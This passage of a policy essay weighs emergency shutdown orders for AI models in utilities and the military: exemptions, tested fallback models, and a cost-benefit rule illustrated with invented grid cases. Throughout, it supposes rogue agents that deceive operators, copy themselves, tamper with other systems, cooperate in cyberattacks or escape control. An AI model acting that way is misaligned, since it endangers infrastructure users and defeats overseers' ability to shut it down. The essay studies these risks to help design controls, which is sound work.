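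That exemption was reasonable because the government feared that outsiders would misuse the models, and a vetted power company is unlikely to attack the grid. The same exemption would be dangerous if the model were working against its users, because it would keep the model running inside the organisations where it could do the most damage. The provider would also have to keep the model's servers on for those organisations, which would give the model more opportunities to escape.

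A standing exemption could also change which models utilities choose. A water company deciding between a narrow model and a frontier model would no longer risk losing the frontier model in a shutdown, so it would have less reason to pay for a fallback. Vendors could advertise their products as safe from shutdown orders, and a developer that wanted to keep its model online in an emergency could offer it cheaply to utilities. Companies would have a financial reason to respond this way, though the June exemption was too brief to show whether they would.

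The Pentagon set stricter conditions when it ordered commanders to remove Claude. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The memo allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". To get one, a unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could approve it. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes the memo as limiting exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

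These conditions discourage frivolous requests, but they favour units that failed to prepare, because only a unit without a working alternative could ask to keep Claude. An emergency order could offer a short delay instead. The grid operator in case D might keep its model for 48 hours, with the agents' permissions removed and an engineer checking every answer, while it arranged another way to do the reviews. If officials believe a system's model is deceiving people, they should refuse even that delay if the system can act without approval.

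### Falling back to a weaker model

Under a proposal called "safe fallback", the grid operator would keep its service but lose the suspect model. Regulators would require AI providers to prepare a replacement for each important use, much as hospitals must have backup power. In an emergency, the provider would switch customers to a weaker but more trustworthy model until it had fixed the fault.

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to watch its network for intruders, and the provider learns that copies of the model are cooperating in a cyberattack. The provider notifies the company and immediately sends the company's requests to an older model, with instructions already adapted for it. The company puts human security experts on call, because the older model will probably miss more intruders. The two organisations have agreed on and tested these steps beforehand. For other uses, the replacement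 might be ordinary software or a person.

Requiring a safe fallback avoids the incentive, which an exemption would create, to put a frontier model into a water plant to protect it from a shutdown. The model would still be shut down, and someone would have to pay for a replacement. Anthropic already switches to a fallback in this way when it blocks individual requests to Fable 5.

But a weaker model may have the same fault. Opus 4.8 was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests after the June order. If the behaviour had been as dangerous as the government believed, switching customers to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the danger. A replacement from another developer would be less likely to share a flaw that came from one company's training methods.

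A fallback that nobody has tested may also fail. The older model might format its answers in a way the customer's other software can't read. The provider might not have enough chips reserved to serve thousands of customers who all switch within minutes. The Pentagon's experience was more encouraging. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that Maven platform users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, Vincent reports. But Michael had an interest in saying so, and the Pentagon had months to make the change.

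Regular drills would reveal many of these problems. The grid operator in case D could run its outage review on the replacement one night a month and compare the results with the usual ones. Somebody would have to pay for the provider to keep an old model ready on hardware it could otherwise use for new ones. The order would also have to leave the replacement running, which a class-wide order might not do.

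### A rule for deciding what to stop

These considerations can be reduced to a simple rule. Officials should stop a system when

p × H > D

where p is the chance that leaving the system on lets the danger continue, H is the harm that stopping it would then prevent, and D is the harm done by stopping it, given its fallback. (The D in the formula has no connection with case D.)

Suppose investigators suspect that the model in case E has learned to deceive its operators. The outage software in case D calls the same model. The alarm assistant in case C uses a different developer's model, and the forecaster in case B runs in the same data centre as E. Officials are considering a three-day halt. They estimate that the agent could do $10 billion of harm if it survived, including the monetary value of deaths and injuries, so H is $10 billion for every system. All the numbers are invented.

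| Case | p | p × H | Harm done by stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pump monitor | 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | Leave on |
| B: demand forecaster | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | Leave on |
| C: alarm summaries | 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | Leave on |
| D: outage review | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1.5 million | Stop |
| E: autonomous agent | 1 in 2 | $5 billion | $20 million | Stop |

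The harm of stopping A is mostly the cost of sending staff to check the pump. Stopping B costs $200,000 a day, because the grid operator uses a cruder forecast and keeps extra generators running. The harm of stopping C is put at $100,000 a day because a busy operator might miss an important alarm. Stopping D costs $500,000 a day in overtime and postponed repairs, and stopping E wastes its developer's work.

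The decision changes when p equals the harm of stopping divided by H. For the agent in case E, this threshold is 1 in 500, so officials would be right to stop it even if they had greatly overestimated the danger. For the alarm assistant, it is about 1 in 33,000, which is so close to the estimate of 1 in 50,000 that the decision could easily be wrong.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. A tested fallback reduces the harm of a three-day halt to $20,000 for B, $30,000 for C and $150,000 for D. Evidence of tampering raises p to 1 in 100. Each cell compares p × H with the harm of stopping.

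| Case | Three-day halt | 30-day halt | Tested fallback | Evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Leave on ($100,000 against $600,000) | Leave on ($100,000 against $6 million) | Stop ($100,000 against $20,000) | Stop ($100 million against $600,000) |
| C | Leave on ($200,000 against $300,000) | Leave on ($200,000 against $3 million) | Stop ($200,000 against $30,000) | Stop ($100 million against $300,000) |
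| D | Stop ($10 million against $1.5 million) | Leave on ($10 million against $15 million) | Stop ($10 million against $150,000) | Stop ($100 million against $1.5 million) |

A tested fallback makes it worth stopping B and C on a slight suspicion, because their operators would lose little. For B, the fallback might be a copy of the forecaster on a server in another building, which would keep sending forecasts to the grid operator while investigators examined the original server.

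Evidence of tampering could be a record of the agent logging in to the forecaster's server, or a difference between the utility's copy of the alarm model and the published one. Either would justify stopping the affected system at once, even without a good fallback, but not stopping every forecaster or alarm assistant in the country.

The longer halt gives an uncomfortable result for case D, since the suspect model stays on only because the grid operator can't manage without it. Officials could still stop it for three days and have the operator use that time to prepare a replacement. With a tested fallback, a 30-day halt would cost $1.5 million, well below the $10 million of expected harm it would prevent.

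The 30-day figures keep p the same because they assume that the danger depends mostly on the first few days. If the risk built up steadily, p would be about ten times higher over 30 days. The outage review should then stop after all ($100 million against $15 million), while B and C would stay on. Officials should therefore decide on each extension separately, counting only the danger and disruption that the extra days would add.

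New evidence can also lower p. If investigators found that a criminal had hijacked the agent in case E and that the model was working normally, p for the outage review might fall to 1 in 100,000. The expected harm of leaving it on would then be $100,000, and the grid operator could use its model again.

### What the rule leaves out

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure well during an emergency. Officials can partly account for this by trying a high and a low estimate. If both give the same answer, as they probably would for case E, officials don't need a more precise estimate. If the answers differ, a partial measure such as removing permissions may be better than either choice.

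The rule also gives bad results when H is very large. If officials raised H from $10 billion to $1 trillion, p × H for the pump monitor would rise to $100,000, ten times the harm of stopping it. They would then switch off the monitor because of a guessed probability of one in ten million. If H stood for human extinction, almost any system would fail the test. To prevent this, officials should set p at zero unless someone can describe how the system could help the agent. Nobody could do so for an offline controller too small to run the agent's model, unless there were signs of tampering.

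Assessing systems one at a time understates the harm of a broad order. A utility that loses its outage software can borrow analysts from a neighbouring utility, but not if that utility has lost the same software. The estimate of D for each system therefore has to account for how many others will stop at the same time.

The rule also leaves open who estimates p and D. The developer usually knows most about p, and the utility knows most about D, but each has an interest in the answer. The official who signs the order may know little about p or D. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that official would be the Secretary of Homeland Security.

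The power to grant exemptions also needs limits, because an official could use it to favour one company's customers over another's. Rozenshtein describes the June order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and calls on Congress to set standards and a process. A few days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but he also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

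### Will officials know enough?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody will have the information such a rule requires. On the day of the June order, Anthropic complained in a statement that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government and the company then disagreed about how serious the problem was.

Information about users is just as hard to collect. On 2 April, Davies issued a revised order to remove Anthropic's software, but the Air Force did not issue its own instructions until 21 May, Breaking Defense reports. In an emergency lasting days, officials would have to rely on existing lists. The inventories that CISA recommends would give them a starting point for estimating D.

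Incident reports can help with p. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare reporting deadlines in several places. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. But developers can report only what they have noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July break-in.

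Developers and governments can also agree in advance on what would justify action. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular precautions if tests show a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability. China's guidelines for generative AI emergencies already sort incidents into four levels of severity.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A shared scale might have narrowed the disagreement in June. It would be less useful if a model acted on its own, because it measures what people could do with the model.

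Even with these preparations, officials will sometimes have to act on poor information. They can limit the damage from a mistake by starting with a measure they can easily reverse, setting an early expiry date and justifying any extension afresh. Operators can restore a hosted model within hours if the suspicion proves wrong. A rogue agent that has copied itself to other machines may be much harder to bring back under control, which is a good reason to stop the agent in case E first and investigate afterwards.

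### Could attackers use the off switch?

Some opponents argue that any mandatory shutdown control would itself be a weakness. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares the AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The piece concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip endangered private messages while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. But it warns that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on AI agents, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt them all. The Washington Examiner goes further in the title of a 2026 piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

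For hosted models, much of the risk that an attacker could trigger a shutdown already exists. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide within hours in June, before any law required it to have a switch, and an attacker who took over a provider's internal controls could do the same today. A law could require companies to maintain those controls without giving the government, or anyone else outside the company, direct access to them. The company's staff could receive the order, verify it and carry it out, and a worldwide shutdown could require approval from several people.

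The objection is more persuasive against switches built into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation, according to Axios. A similar proposal that year would have let a regulator renew each chip's licence remotely. Slashdot reports that the second proposal warned cybercriminals might target such a kill switch if developers implemented it badly. An attacker with one stolen signing key could then disable chips in many data centres at once.

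Attackers might also trigger a shutdown without breaking into anything, by faking evidence that a model had gone rogue. They would have a reason to do this if the grid operator's replacement model was easier to fool. Officials would need to verify the evidence, and the operator would need to secure the replacement as carefully as the original.

The CyberScoop piece recommends alternatives including mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These could make an emergency less likely, but they would not stop an agent that was already loose, so developers of frontier models also need a reliable way to switch their models off.

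The case for a remote switch is much weaker for small embedded models. If a shutdown law covered the pump monitor in case A, water companies might have to connect thousands of offline controllers to a network so that someone could turn them off remotely. That would give attackers a route into equipment they currently cannot reach. A switch on the controller would let the plant's staff disconnect the monitor without adding that risk.
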